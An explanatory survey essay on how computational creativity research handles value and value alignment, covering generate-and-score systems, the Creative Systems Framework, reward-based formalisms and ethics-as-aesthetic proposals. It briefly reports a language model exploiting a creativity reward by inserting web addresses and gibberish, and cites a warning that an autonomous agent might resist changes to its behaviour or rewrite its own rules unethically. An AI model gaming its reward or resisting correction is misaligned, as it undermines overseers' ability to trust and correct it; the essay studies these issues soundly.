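# Human values in creative AI agents: how computational creativity research has approached value alignment

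## What "value" means in computational creativity and in AI alignment

Computational creativity is the field that builds and studies software intended to behave creatively. Its programs write poems and stories, paint, compose, invent recipes and board games, make jokes and form mathematical concepts. The field draws on computer science, cognitive science, philosophy and the arts. Some researchers want computers that create with people, and others want programs that count as creators in their own right. Both aims appear in the call for papers on the Association for Computational Creativity's *Full Papers* page.

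The Association for Computational Creativity has organised the field's annual meeting, the International Conference on Computational Creativity (ICCC), since it began in Lisbon in 2010. The community is small, with 27 full papers, 38 short papers and 84 registered attendees at the 2026 conference in Coimbra (Association for Computational Creativity, 2026). The organisers define the field as covering systems whose results or behaviour independent observers would consider creative, so the definition depends partly on an audience's judgement.

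In computational creativity, "value" refers to how good a program's output is. It is one of the field's basic terms because a program that makes things needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad. Researchers in AI alignment use the word for what people care about, and they try to make AI systems act in accord with it.

Most definitions of creativity have two parts. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) take theirs from Runco and Jaeger, who required a creative thing to be original and effective, meaning useful or fit for its purpose. This excludes both a random string of letters, which has no use, and a copied sonnet, which isn't original. Margaret Boden, whose work on creativity and computers has guided much of the field, required ideas or artefacts to be new, surprising and valuable. A competent variation on a familiar kind of painting is new in the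 narrow sense that nobody has painted it before, but it isn't surprising. Patent law makes a similar distinction by requiring a useful, previously undisclosed invention to also not be obvious to someone skilled in the trade.

Boden also sorted creative work by the kind of surprise involved. A creator may combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, explore what an existing style allows, or change the style so that previously inconceivable things become possible. Changes of style are hard to judge by any fixed measure of value, because a work that breaks the rules of its style tends to score badly by them.

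### The generate-and-score loop

Many creative systems have different parts but share one plan, which Ventura's *How to Build a CC System* sets out as a general recipe. It starts from the observation that creative tasks are not ordinary optimisation problems, because there are many interesting songs or theorems but no best one. The program therefore looks for candidates that clear a threshold, not for a maximum.

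The designer of a small program that writes rhyming couplets first collects a knowledge base, such as a few thousand existing couplets and a rhyming dictionary. From this the program learns a model of the domain, such as which words tend to follow which. A generator uses the model to produce rough drafts in an internal form, perhaps a metrical pattern with two rhyme words fixed at the line ends. The program scores each draft, discards or reworks the weak ones, and turns the rest into finished verse. It then scores the verse by different criteria, such as how it sounds when read aloud. The program releases whatever passes both tests, or generates again if nothing does.

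The simplest scoring rule in Ventura's recipe is a weighted sum:

score(g) = α · value(g) + (1 − α) · novelty(g)

Here g is the draft, and α sets the weight of value relative to novelty. Both component scores and α range from 0 to 1. Novelty measures distance from known artefacts, including the program's own earlier successes, so the program gains nothing by repeating itself. Value measures how well the draft meets what the field calls an aesthetic, meaning any standard by which a system judges its artefacts, not only beauty. For poetry, Ventura suggests asking whether the text makes sense, whether its theme will keep a reader interested, how it handles metre and rhyme, and whether its cultural references fit.

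For example, suppose α is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.7. A good couplet copied from the knowledge base might score 0.9 for value and 0 for novelty, giving a combined score of 0.54. A string of random words might score 0.1 for value and 1 for novelty, giving 0.46. Both fall below the threshold. A new couplet that rhymes, scans and makes sense might score 0.8 for value and 0.7 for novelty, giving 0.76, so the program keeps it.

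The source of the aesthetic therefore matters. As Ventura notes, the simplest approach is for the designer to choose the measures and give them to the program. A program can also learn an aesthetic from examples of good and bad work, which makes it more independent, though its designer may no longer be able to tell what standard it applies. More elaborate programs revise their aesthetic over time in response to feedback.

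Sims (2026) examined five AI art systems in *Theory as Architecture*, which won the best paper award at ICCC 2026, and concluded that "the aesthetics is ad hoc." One of the systems, Botto, critiques its own drafts for composition, lighting, narrative, audience appeal, "meme potential" and signs of machine-made slop, and its documentation gives no principle that unifies these criteria. A community vote then trains the model that pre-selects its candidates. Sims objects more broadly that such standards mostly filter work that the generator would have produced anyway. The main exception is AARON, a drawing program into which the artist Harold Cohen wrote some 300 rules over nearly five decades, because its rules shaped the composition itself. If Sims is right about taste, the same applies to ethics, so adding a moral criterion to the filter would change what a system releases but not what it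 generates.

Franceschelli and Musolesi find the same loop in agents built around large language models, which can evaluate their own output, gather more evidence or try another tool, and return an answer only when it passes. But the standard is now harder to see. The designer of an older couplet program could read out its list of criteria, whereas a language model asked to pick the better of two couplets applies a standard that nobody wrote down. In an abstract among the Association for Computational Creativity's *Accepted Papers* for 2025, Tony Veale wrote that generative systems may already meet a popular definition of computational creativity without embodying any explicit theory of it.

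### Value alignment

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) analysed 172 papers on value alignment, 85 of them in full, and found that definitions of the term were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They propose defining it as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in diverse contexts. The process must work within the cognitive limits of both humans and machines, and balance the conflicting ethical and political demands that arise from different groups' values.

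On this account, alignment is an ongoing process. People and agents first have to identify the relevant values and make them usable in a particular setting. They then have to keep checking and correcting the fit, because values and circumstances change. One of the review's examples is a social media user who at first wants entertainment but later wants to protect their mental health by scrolling less. The recommender system that served the earlier wish is now misaligned, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

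McKinlay and colleagues also found researchers using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they distinguish the three. Values are the most abstract. They become goals in a given context, and preferences are priorities among options. For a program that writes couplets for a wedding, kindness would be a value, writing a verse that humiliates no guest would be a goal, and choosing one draft over another would express a preference. A program that learns only the preferences may never learn the value behind them.

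Researchers also distinguish normative alignment, which is deciding what values a system should follow, from technical alignment, which is getting it to follow them. The surveyed literature focused heavily on technical alignment. The review's search for papers ended in November 2023, when the field had hardly begun to deal with agents built on language models.

### Three senses of one word

When McKinlay and colleagues screened titles and abstracts, they excluded papers that used "values" in a sense that was not social or ethical. This would have ruled out a paper on what makes a computer-written poem valuable. The exclusion was sensible, and it shows how differently the two literatures use the word. Writers on creative agents use it in at least three senses, often without saying when they switch.

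In computational creativity, "value" most commonly means the worth of an artefact, such as how good a couplet is as a couplet. In *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, Jordanous considers value from four standard viewpoints in creativity research. A product has value if it is good of its kind, a process if it teaches something or transfers to other problems, and a creator if its contribution to its field matters more than others' contributions. Creative activity also has value for its surroundings if it benefits the outside world. This last kind of value is closest to ethics, but Jordanous illustrates it with the media attention AARON drew and the screensaver it inspired, without considering harm.

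"Value" can also refer to what matters to the agent itself. Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish the qualities of a creative product from the nature of its producer, under which they list motivation, personality and a value system of its own. They argue that agents built on language models lack intrinsic motivation, a drive that comes from the agent's own interest in a task rather than from a request. Ventura's requirement for the producer is weaker. A creative system must be intentional, meaning that it works towards a goal and that its product reflects its process. The goal may come entirely from the designer, so the couplet program can fully satisfy Ventura's definition even if nothing matters to it.

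A designer's values are easy to mistake for an agent's own, because both can be inside the program. McKinlay and colleagues contrast values that designers embed in an agent with values held by the people it serves, which the agent has to interpret. They think clear embedded values are safer, since an agent that valued only satisfying its stakeholders would be flexible but unpredictable. But embedded values still belong to the designer, and a program that refuses to write insults because of a rule in its code does not itself care about courtesy.

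Human values are what people hold to be good or important, whether moral, social or artistic. They overlap with the worth of an artefact because, in Ventura's account, the practitioners of a domain typically ascribe that worth, and practitioners have values of their own. Ventura's sample criteria also go beyond taste. A recipe should be healthy and affordable, a joke's potential to shock or insult is worth measuring, and a recipe generator might rule out combining meat and dairy. A system's aesthetic can therefore include public health, respect for others and, in an observant Jewish kitchen, religious law. This is workable as engineering, but a single score hides which concern produced it, and the concerns do not carry equal weight. McKinlay and colleagues compare a model whose inoffensive pictures are not to some users' taste with a system that pushes a certain group towards longer jail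 sentences. Both are misaligned with somebody, but only the second is intolerable, and they add that deciding which misalignments to tolerate is itself a value judgement.

### A forged letter

An example shows why the senses of "value" need to be separated. Suppose a program that writes letters in the style of historical figures produces a "lost" letter in which a famous scientist admits to stealing a discovery. The vocabulary fits the decade, the dates agree with the known diaries, the voice is perfect, and no surviving letter contains a similar confession. Under the rule used for the couplets, the letter might score 0.95 for value and 0.9 for novelty, for a total of 0.93, far above the couplet's 0.76. It is also surprising. But if someone slips it into an archive, it will deceive historians and damage the dead scientist's reputation.

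Basing the program's standards on different practitioners helps less than it seems to. Forgers would admire the letter, while archivists asked to judge it as a historical document would give it no value. The ethical verdict would then depend on how the designer drew the boundaries of the domain, and "period letters" is a respectable domain for a novelist's assistant. If the same text appeared in a novel, where every reader knows it is fiction, the objection would largely disappear, but the letter's score would stay the same because Ventura's value function takes only the artefact as input. The harm in a forgery comes from what someone does with it and what others are led to believe. Refining the program's taste would not supply that information, so the evaluation would have to cover the act of releasing the letter and the people it reaches.

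Asking what matters to the agent does not settle the case, because an agent with concerns of its own may behave well or badly. The letter means nothing to a program built on Ventura's plan. An agent with a drive of its own, such as curiosity, might find forgery absorbing because it is difficult, and an agent that cared about honesty might refuse.

Forgery does not always go against human values, either. In occupied France, forged identity papers saved Jewish families from deportation, and most people now honour the forgers. A rule that scores every forged document zero would undervalue those papers. People value both truthfulness and the protection of life, and in that case the two conflicted.

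### The state of the work

Research on value alignment within computational creativity is small, mostly theoretical and scattered over separate proposals. No title in the Association for Computational Creativity's *Accepted Papers* for 2026 mentions human values or value alignment, though the word "alignment" appears once, in the title of a paper on generative audio. The closest papers are Jekaterina Kaizere's proposal for an "ecological evaluation layer" and a paper by James Morgan and Margareta Ackerman on the risks of optimising creative AI for engagement. Titles are a crude guide, because the list also includes papers on how artists get round censorship in image generators and on a "consent-first" sketching tool, which clearly touch on values under other names. Even so, if the field had an established research programme on alignment, more of the titles would reflect it.

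Some existing proposals have an agent judge its own behaviour by ethical criteria, some would have it learn norms from stories, and others start from the agent's motives or the freedom of those around it. They share no test, and the wider alignment literature had none either. McKinlay and colleagues found that most evaluations in that literature relied on simulations or theoretical proofs, usually in scenarios the researchers had devised for their own method, and that very few studies brought people and agents together to test whether alignment had occurred.

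## Where values enter formal models of a creative agent

The proposals share no test, but many computational creativity researchers describe agents using the same formal vocabulary. It grew out of Boden's theory, which describes creativity as the exploration of a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought such as jazz or a school of architecture. Critics complained that the idea lacked detail. In response, Wiggins (2006) defined it as a set of mathematical objects, one of which represents the standard of value, in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*.

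### The Creative Systems Framework

Wiggins's Creative Systems Framework models creating as a search through a set of possibilities. When a program writes a new couplet, it finds one that was already in that set.

The universe, U, contains every possible concept as a separate point, whether the concept is a finished poem, half a line or an abstract idea. It also contains the empty concept, like a blank page, where a search can begin. U has to be larger than any one style because Boden's most radical kind of creativity changes the style, and that change would be meaningless if U contained nothing outside the current style.

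The validity rules, R, score each concept from 0 to 1 on how far it counts as an example of its kind. Concepts that score at least 0.5 make up the conceptual space. For the couplet program, R would score a text on whether it has two rhyming lines, not on its quality.

The search rules, T, determine how the agent moves from the concepts it already has to new ones. Wiggins separates them from R so that the framework can describe two composers who work in the same style by different methods. One composer's method may be unable to produce a good piece even though the piece fits the style.

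The evaluation rules, E, give each concept another score from 0 to 1, for quality. Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, illustrates the difference with a poetry generator called McGONAGALL. A text is acceptable if it obeys the program's grammar, and its quality depends on its rhythm and on how close it comes to an intended message. The program searches with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better old ones.

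One step of the search is then

c_out = ⟨⟨R, T, E⟩⟩(c_in)

where c_in is the list of concepts the agent is working on, c_out is the list it has after the step, and the double brackets stand for the procedure that turns the rules into a working search. Because E is an input to that procedure, a standard can direct what the agent makes as well as filter the results. Sims found that most AI art systems use theirs only as a filter.

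Wiggins defines value as the property that makes an artefact desirable in its context, without specifying who desires it. E, the set of rules for evaluating artefacts, may contain "whatever criteria we may consider appropriate". He calls the question of value fundamentally important but thinks it "can safely be left for another time". He was right for his purpose, since the search works the same way whatever E contains, but this also means the framework applies equally to a program designed to forge art and one designed with scruples.

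The framework is still useful for working out how the placement of a moral rule affects what an agent does. Suppose a designer wants to stop the letter-writing program from producing forgeries. If the ban goes into R, a forged confession no longer counts as a valid letter, but the search may still stray outside the valid concepts, which Wiggins calls aberration. *Creative Systems, Agents and Societies* (Linkola, 2022) explains that a system that finds valued concepts there may have reason to adjust its conceptual space. E still rates the forged confession highly, so the agent might drop the ban just as it might drop a genre convention stored in R.

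If the ban on forgery goes into T, the search avoids forgeries, but they still score well under E, and a change of search method could bring them back. Only a ban in E lowers the forged letter's score, making it a worse result by the agent's own standard. Honesty then becomes one consideration among several, though, and a brilliant enough style might outweigh it.

An evaluation can also be too strict. Wiggins uses "uninspiration" for when an agent finds nothing of value. In the hopeless case, nothing in the whole universe passes the evaluation, and Linkola's remedy is to change the evaluation standards. The framework therefore allows agents to revise E, but choosing between revisions requires a further evaluation. Ritchie's version includes that further evaluation but doesn't specify its content either.

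### Choosing actions by value, validity and novelty

Wiggins treated the search step as a black box that takes in concepts and returns concepts. *Action Selection in the Creative Systems Framework* (Linkola, Guckelsberger and Kantosalo, 2020) details what happens inside that step in order to describe an agent that decides what to do next. It separates the concept, which is the agent's internal idea, from the artefact that expresses it in the world. The concept of a flying horse, for example, can become a poem or a painting.

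The agent's position consists of its current concept and artefact. It scores the concept, the artefact and their combination separately for value, validity and novelty. For example, a picture of a bird is a valid expression of freedom, but if the bird is a penguin, the expression may be less elegant, which lowers its value. The agent judges novelty against its own history.

In a full cycle, the agent observes its position, assesses it, filters out unsuitable actions, predicts where the remaining actions would lead, chooses one and executes it. Simple agents skip some of these steps.

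Filtering and prediction are the steps most relevant to human values. The filter can apply rules that the agent may never break, such as a limit on how much of a canvas can be red. Such a rule could ban forged letters, although E would still rate forgeries highly. Linkola and colleagues consider prediction essential when actions are costly or irreversible, and they add that in safety-critical domains an action may harm people. But the agent predicts only the next concept and artefact, with their expected value, validity and novelty. It would foresee that a forged letter would be well made, but not that it would deceive a historian, unless someone had already written the historian's interests into the evaluation.

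As in Ventura's recipe, the agent looks for a result that scores well enough rather than the best one. Linkola and colleagues note that creativity has no universal criteria for optimality, and Linkola's thesis explains why. Even when an open-ended problem has a best solution, finding it does not make the others useless. Judgements of creativity are also highly subjective, and people can fully understand a work only in the context that produced it.

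Without an optimum, the agent needs a rule for stopping. It may stop when all its scores pass certain thresholds, when it predicts that more work is unlikely to improve them, or when it runs out of time. The thresholds are also value judgements, since they set how good the work must be. Because there may be no best result, a designer can't defend the agent's standard by showing that it leads to one.

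### Markov decision processes and reward

Researchers elsewhere in AI usually use a Markov decision process to describe an agent that makes a series of decisions. It has four parts, ⟨S, A, T, R⟩, where T and R are unrelated to Wiggins's rules. S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. R is the reward, a number the agent receives after each action. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

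For a program that writes couplets, the state could be the words written so far, and an action could be adding a word. The reward would be zero until the couplet was complete, and would then equal the couplet's score.

The agent tries to maximise its return, which is typically the sum of its future rewards, often with later ones counting for less. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there:

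v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | s_t = s]

Here G_t is the return from time t onwards, and E_π is the average over what might happen under the policy π. "Value" here has another technical meaning, a forecast of reward, which doesn't imply that the reward is good for anyone. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Once somebody has fixed the reward and how to add it up, there is a best way to behave, which creative problems tend to lack.

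### Mapping one formalism onto the other

People often call AI systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, creative on intuition alone. In *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024) wanted a firmer basis for such judgments. Translating a Markov decision process into the Creative Systems Framework would let researchers apply Boden's categories to many existing systems.

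The difficulty is deciding what should count as a concept. Lahikainen and colleagues list eleven candidates and work out three: a state, a transition (a state, an action and the state that follows) and a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions). They reject single actions because many problems offer only a few, which a search would soon exhaust. They also reject policies because searching among them seems closer to looking for better rules than to looking for better work.

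| Creative Systems Framework | State as concept | Transition as concept | Trajectory as concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the state belongs to the state space | Probability of the transition under the policy and the environment | Probability of the trajectory under the policy and the environment |
| Search | Moving one step under the policy | Moving to the next transition under the policy | Extending the trajectory by one step under the policy |
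| Evaluation (rescaled to 0–1) | Agent's estimate of the state's value | Reward for the transition | Agent's estimate of the final state's value |
| Exploratory creativity | Finding new states with enough estimated value | Finding new transitions with enough reward | Finding new trajectories that end in a state with enough estimated value |

The mappings also cover transformational creativity, in which the agent changes its policy and can then reach new, valued concepts. They do not separately cover Boden's category of combining familiar ideas.

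Each version leaves out part of what Boden or Wiggins described. If concepts are states, the agent cannot enlarge its conceptual space because it cannot change the state space, which rules out what Boden considered the deepest kind of creativity. Lahikainen and colleagues suggest using the agent's own model of the possible states instead. If concepts are transitions or trajectories, the agent can change its conceptual space, but only by changing its policy, whereas Wiggins kept the validity rules and the search rules independent. Validity also depends on what the agent is likely to do. Wiggins meant R, in a social setting, to record what people agree to call a sonnet, and these versions have no counterpart to that agreement.

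The match between evaluation and reward is the closest in meaning and the one that matters for human values, but it is inexact. A reward can be any real number, while an evaluation runs from 0 to 1, and Lahikainen and colleagues leave open how to convert one into the other. They also leave open what the reward measures, including whether it covers novelty, so the mapping doesn't determine whether an agent that pursues reward will actively explore.

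Another assumption of the 2024 mapping is that the agent cannot change its rewards. It can revise its estimates of value as it learns, but these only predict rewards that come from outside, so whoever specifies the problem sets the agent's standard. An earlier mapping by Colin and colleagues, onto a more elaborate kind of decision process, did let the evaluation change.

### A creativity score used as a reward

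Franceschelli (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity*, put a specific measure in the place of the reward. His doctoral thesis uses reinforcement learning, in which a language model produces texts and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward is a score called CoVO, short for "context-based value and originality":

score(z, x) = λ_v log p(z | x) − λ_o log p(x | z)

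Here z is the request and x is the text written in reply. The probabilities come from a fixed copy of the original model, and the two λs weight the terms. The value term, log p(z | x), is high when the request is easy to guess from the text, so a sonnet counts as good to the extent that it is recognisably the one the user asked for. The originality term, −log p(x | z), is high when the original model would be unlikely to write that text.

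To estimate the value term, Franceschelli adds a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the poem and measures how probable the request is as an answer. He averages both terms over length because a text's probability falls as it gets longer.

Some invented figures show how the terms interact. Suppose both weights are 1 and the probabilities are averages per word. A stock verse with p(z | x) = 0.5 and p(x | z) = 0.8 has a value of −0.69 and an originality of 0.22, for a total of −0.47. A fresher verse with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 has a value of −0.92 and an originality of 1.20, for a total of 0.29. Gibberish with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1 totals −0.69, the lowest of the three. But if the gibberish is stranger, with p(x | z) = 0.01, its originality rises to 4.61 and its total to 1.61, much higher than either verse's.

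Bayes' theorem explains why this can happen. With equal weights and exact probabilities, the score equals log p(z) − log p(x). Since p(z) is the same for every reply to a given request, the ranking depends only on how improbable the text is overall. Averaging over length makes this equality inexact, so fit to the request still has some effect on the ranking in practice.

For the poetry tests, Franceschelli trained Meta's Llama 3 8B language model on requests for ballads, haiku, hymns, limericks and sonnets in five tones. He tested it on those requests and on unfamiliar ones, such as a whimsical ode. He tried the plain score, two versions that rescaled its terms separately, and a method that ranked the texts on each term and trained the model to prefer those with the best combined rank.

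With the plain score, the model's adherence to line-level rules of form on unfamiliar requests rose from 0.33 to 0.53. The model also recited existing texts, answering requests for hymns with parts of the Song of Solomon, the Declaration of Independence and "Joy to the World". Training did not eliminate these recitations, even though they had very low originality scores.

The rescaled versions had the opposite problem. On unfamiliar requests, the share of poems that contained only correct words fell from 1.00 to 0.40 in one version and 0.60 in the other. Some poems had web addresses in the middle, which raised their originality scores. Franceschelli describes this as adversarial exploitation of the score. One limerick that includes "It's a poem, man, for all my poem to eat" got a value score of −0.35, higher than the −0.96 for the ranking method's highest-valued poem, a coherent ballad about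 a maiden whose lover returns. Repeating the word "poem" presumably makes it easy to guess that the request was for a poem. Franceschelli judged the ranking method the best at balancing quality with originality.

The effects were smaller in the mathematics tests. Franceschelli applied the score to the written working of a model already trained on mathematics, and in some runs added a reward for the right answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the plain score raised accuracy from 77.79% to 78.85%, or 14 more correct answers out of 1,319. On the harder MATH set, accuracy rose from 34.37% to 34.40%. The ranking method gave the most varied wording but slightly lower accuracy on GSM8K. Unlike poems, mathematics answers can be checked against an answer key, independently of the score.

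Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, repeated the work with a newer training method and found larger gains in originality. On familiar requests, the longest passage that Llama 3 8B copied from an existing poem shrank from 149 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 8. Adherence to line-level rules fell from 0.36 to 0.08, but adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model brought it back to 0.30, and the longest copied passage was then 16 tokens. On NoveltyBench, which asks for ten answers to each prompt and counts how many are really different, a smaller Llama model's average rose from 4.31 to 8.71, with no significant change in quality.

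These are real improvements in variety, but they are improvements in value only if one accepts the score's definition of value as effectiveness alone. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that they had yet to test whether the score agrees with human judgement, and that other cultures may have different theories of creativity.

### Who supplies the standard

The score would be a poor way to judge the forged letter, because the formula has no term for the people the letter might harm. If a user asks for a lost confession by a famous scientist, the value term rises as the text reads more clearly as that confession. The user's request defines success, and the language model's training data define what is usual.

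Even so, CoVO comes closer than the more general models to identifying whose wishes count. Linkola observes that a creative system is commonly defined as one able to generate new and valuable things, without specifying who assesses the value or by which standards. The assessor could be the system itself, another program, the designer or an outsider, and in most cases a human makes the final judgement. These assessors may disagree. The mathematics would work equally well whether a forger or an archivist wrote the rules in E, set the thresholds at which an agent stops, or chose the reward in a Markov decision process.

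## Ethics as the standard by which an agent judges its behaviour

Dan Ventura and Darin Gates proposed in 2018 that a creative agent's evaluation rules should include an ethics. Their paper *Ethics as Aesthetic*, from that year's ICCC conference in Salamanca (dblp, *9th ICCC 2018*, 2018), treats an agent's behaviour as the artefact it creates. Four years later, Brown and Ventura summarised the idea in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity* and tried to express its standards mathematically.

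Brown and Ventura describe the 2018 proposal as having two levels. At the base level, an agent scores possible actions by a normative ethics, a general theory of what makes actions right or wrong. At the meta level, a program creates ethical systems and scores them by further criteria.

### Scoring actions

Suppose a user asks the letter-writing program for the scientist's lost confession. A program that judges letters would compare drafts, while one that judges its own behaviour would compare handing over an unmarked letter, handing over one with a printed line identifying it as fiction, and refusing.

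A utilitarian ethics ranks actions by their expected effect on everyone's welfare, so the program has to estimate who is asking. Suppose it estimates a 0.9 probability that the user is a novelist and a 0.1 probability that the user is a forger. An unmarked letter does 5 units of good for the novelist and 100 units of harm with the forger, so its expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. A marked letter is less convenient for the novelist, at 4 units of good, but does only 5 units of harm with the forger, who might remove the line. Its expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1. Refusing scores 0, so the program provides the marked letter. An ethics of duty that forbids deception would rule out the unmarked letter without this calculation and permit the other two actions.

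The two theories lead to different actions when a family in occupied France asks for false identity papers. The utilitarian program forges them, while the program forbidden to deceive anyone refuses.

Judging actions solves part of the problem with the forged letter, because the evaluation covers the letter's release and the people it reaches. It also weakens Sims's complaint about standards that only filter, since an action an agent considers and rejects harms nobody.

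Much of this resembles machine ethics, the field that tries to make artificial agents behave ethically. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes most of that field's technical work as implementing parts of a normative theory, with little discussion of which theory to choose. An agent on the base level does the same, but it might also invent actions its designer never listed, such as adding the printed line. Ventura and Gates, however, examined several classical theories as standards for behaviour and concluded that choosing among them was fraught.

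### Scoring ethical systems

The meta level was a response to that difficulty and is the most far-reaching part of the paper. At this level, a program would create sets of ethical principles much as other programs create poems. The criteria for scoring these sets include novelty, utility, fairness, generality (how well the principles extend to new cases) and comprehensibility.

For the letter-writing program, the meta level might produce three codes and score them as follows:

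| Code | Novelty | Utility | Fairness | Generality | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never make a document that could pass as genuine | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Make whatever does the most good on balance | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Make a convincing document only if its readers know it is invented, or if the truth would help someone kill or imprison the innocent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

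If all the criteria have equal weight, the code with exceptions scores highest, with an average of 0.66, followed by the greatest-good code at 0.56 and the flat ban at 0.54. If comprehensibility counts for half the total and the other criteria share the rest equally, the flat ban scores highest, at 0.71. If generality counts for half instead, the greatest-good code scores highest, at 0.73.

The program then uses the winning code to score actions at the base level. It refuses to make the French family's papers if the winner is the flat ban, and makes them if the winner is either of the other codes. A designer's preference for rules that are easy to understand would therefore be enough to decide whether the family could escape.

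The separate scores need ethical judgement too. Scoring a code for utility requires a view of whose benefit counts, and Brown and Ventura note that researchers have identified mutually incompatible properties of fair systems. The meta level therefore replaces the choice of an ethics with a choice of criteria for comparing ethical systems, and those criteria need their own justification. A third level could choose between sets of criteria, but it would need criteria as well. Brown and Ventura suggest a further level that assesses the process of searching for ethical systems, and they expect this to be no easier. The 2018 conference included a related paper by Paul Bodily and Ventura with the phrase "an aesthetic for aesthetics" in its title.

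A designer can end this regress by fixing the criteria at some level, and the designer's values then govern every level below. The philosopher John Rawls described another approach, reflective equilibrium, in which people revise principles that conflict with their firm judgements about cases, and judgements that conflict with well-supported principles. The two levels could work this way if the refusal to help the French family counted against the flat ban, but people would still have to supply the firm judgement that the refusal was wrong.

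*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of implemented systems, warns that an autonomous agent might resist changes to its behaviour, or encourage unethical changes to its own rules. A program that can rewrite its ethics has more opportunity to encourage unethical changes.

### Quick decisions and legal judgements

Brown and Ventura distinguish two settings in which a computer might need an ethics, which correspond roughly to the two levels. An agent acting in the world must respond to a situation S before the moment passes. Its ethical system, P, computes

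(b*, A) = P(S) within time t

where b* is the best behaviour and A is an analysis of why it is best. A self-driving car may have a fraction of a second to do this. Brown and Ventura don't consider this deep ethical decision-making, since the agent has no time for it and can only apply an ethics that someone worked out beforehand.

They regard A as much more significant than b*. In a trolley problem, for example, someone must choose which of two groups of people a runaway tram will kill, and philosophers pose the problem to learn the reasons for the choice. The agent may compute A slowly after it has acted, as people often do with their own justifications. This gives it time to produce a readable explanation, but that explanation may not describe what caused the action. An investigator would also want the record of the original computation, which may be hard to follow.

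An agent in this setting is much like one in a Markov decision process, but Brown and Ventura want to avoid simply maximising long-term utility. The agent can't model everyone around it or calculate every outcome in time. It also has to learn its utility function from its training examples and the outcomes of its own decisions, so the function may change. Brown and Ventura would judge such an agent by whether its decisions follow compact, consistent principles that extend to new cases and ignore irrelevant details, and would give somewhat less weight to novelty.

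Their other setting is law, where there is time to deliberate. Lawmakers draft a code C, and lawyers and judges build up a body of commentary and earlier rulings, C′. Given a dispute D, the judge produces an outcome O and a justification J:

(O, J) = P(C, C′, D)

Suppose a collector buys the scientist's confession and sues the dealer when it proves false. O may only be a refund or no refund, while J has to include an explanation of what the dealer owed the buyer and why. Brown and Ventura find creative work in drafting the code, presenting the facts so that the law applies to them clearly, and reasoning from both to a verdict. The code is poor if ordinary cases require a lot of overly fine distinctions.

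Novelty is awkward in this setting because people expect judges to respect precedent. Brown and Ventura point out that nobody wants a program to legalise murder for the sake of novelty. They look for novelty mainly in the arguments, such as a new principle that explains many accepted decisions.

### Measuring an ethical code by its complexity

To put numbers on such qualities, Brown and Ventura turn to algorithmic information theory, which studies objects through the computer programs that could produce them. Mondol and Brown (2021), in *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory*, had already used it to define novelty and value for creative work of any kind. The basic quantity is Kolmogorov complexity:

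K(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

Here s is a string of symbols, such as the text of a legal code, p is a program, |p| is its length, and U is a universal computer, which can run any program. K(s) is the length of the shortest program that prints s. A string of 1,000 ones has very low complexity because a program needs only the symbol and the number of repetitions, which takes about 10 bits. A record of 1,000 coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about 1,000 bits because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

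An ethical code has low complexity if it derives all its verdicts from one principle, and high complexity if it assigns an arbitrary verdict to every case. Complexity alone doesn't make a code better or worse. Brown and Ventura give "kill all who oppose us" as an example of a simple but unwise ethics.

For value, Mondol and Brown use logical depth, an idea from the physicist Charles Bennett:

depth_c(s) = min { time(p) : U(p) = s and |p| ≤ K(s) + c }

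The depth of s is the running time of the fastest program that prints s and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. For example, suppose K(s) is 100 bits, c is 10, and three programs print s. One is 100 bits long and takes a billion steps, another is 104 bits and takes a million, and the last is 900 bits and copies out the text in a thousand. The last is over the 110-bit limit, so the depth of s is a million steps.

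This definition rests on the idea that a valuable object saves its recipient work. Mondol and Brown compare a record of coin tosses with an algebra book. The tosses contain a lot of information but have little value, and a short program that contains them runs quickly. The book's theorems all follow from a few definitions and axioms, so its complexity is low, but rederiving them would take a long time. A deep legal code would likewise compress the lessons of many difficult cases into a form that judges can use without repeating the work.

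Novelty requires a comparison with existing work. Brown and Ventura use conditional complexity:

K(s | T) = min { |p| : U(p, T) = s }

K(s | T) is the length of the shortest program that prints s when it also has access to T, a set of existing objects. The new object s is novel if access to T hardly shortens the program, so that K(s | T) ≈ K(s). Let T contain the world's traffic codes. A new traffic code that copies one of them but lowers a speed limit isn't novel, because a short program can identify the original and make the change. A traffic code that auctions the right of way at every junction would need a much longer program, although T would still help with the legal vocabulary.

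Mondol and Brown's own definition is more elaborate. They first extract a model, M, of what the existing works have in common. M might be a general recipe for paintings of rain, which produces a particular painting when given the positions of the drops. The positions in the new painting are d, and those in the old paintings are dᵢ. Then

novelty = K(d | {dᵢ}) − K(d)

which reaches its maximum, zero, when the old positions give no help in describing the new ones. This separates the style from the individual work. But if a painter places the drops at random every time, the old positions never help, and each painting counts as almost perfectly novel.

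Random text also scores highly on the simpler measure, just as Franceschelli's creativity score could favour gibberish. Logical depth corrects for this because random text has little depth. Using both measures is therefore better in principle than using a score that rewards improbability, though Franceschelli could at least calculate his score.

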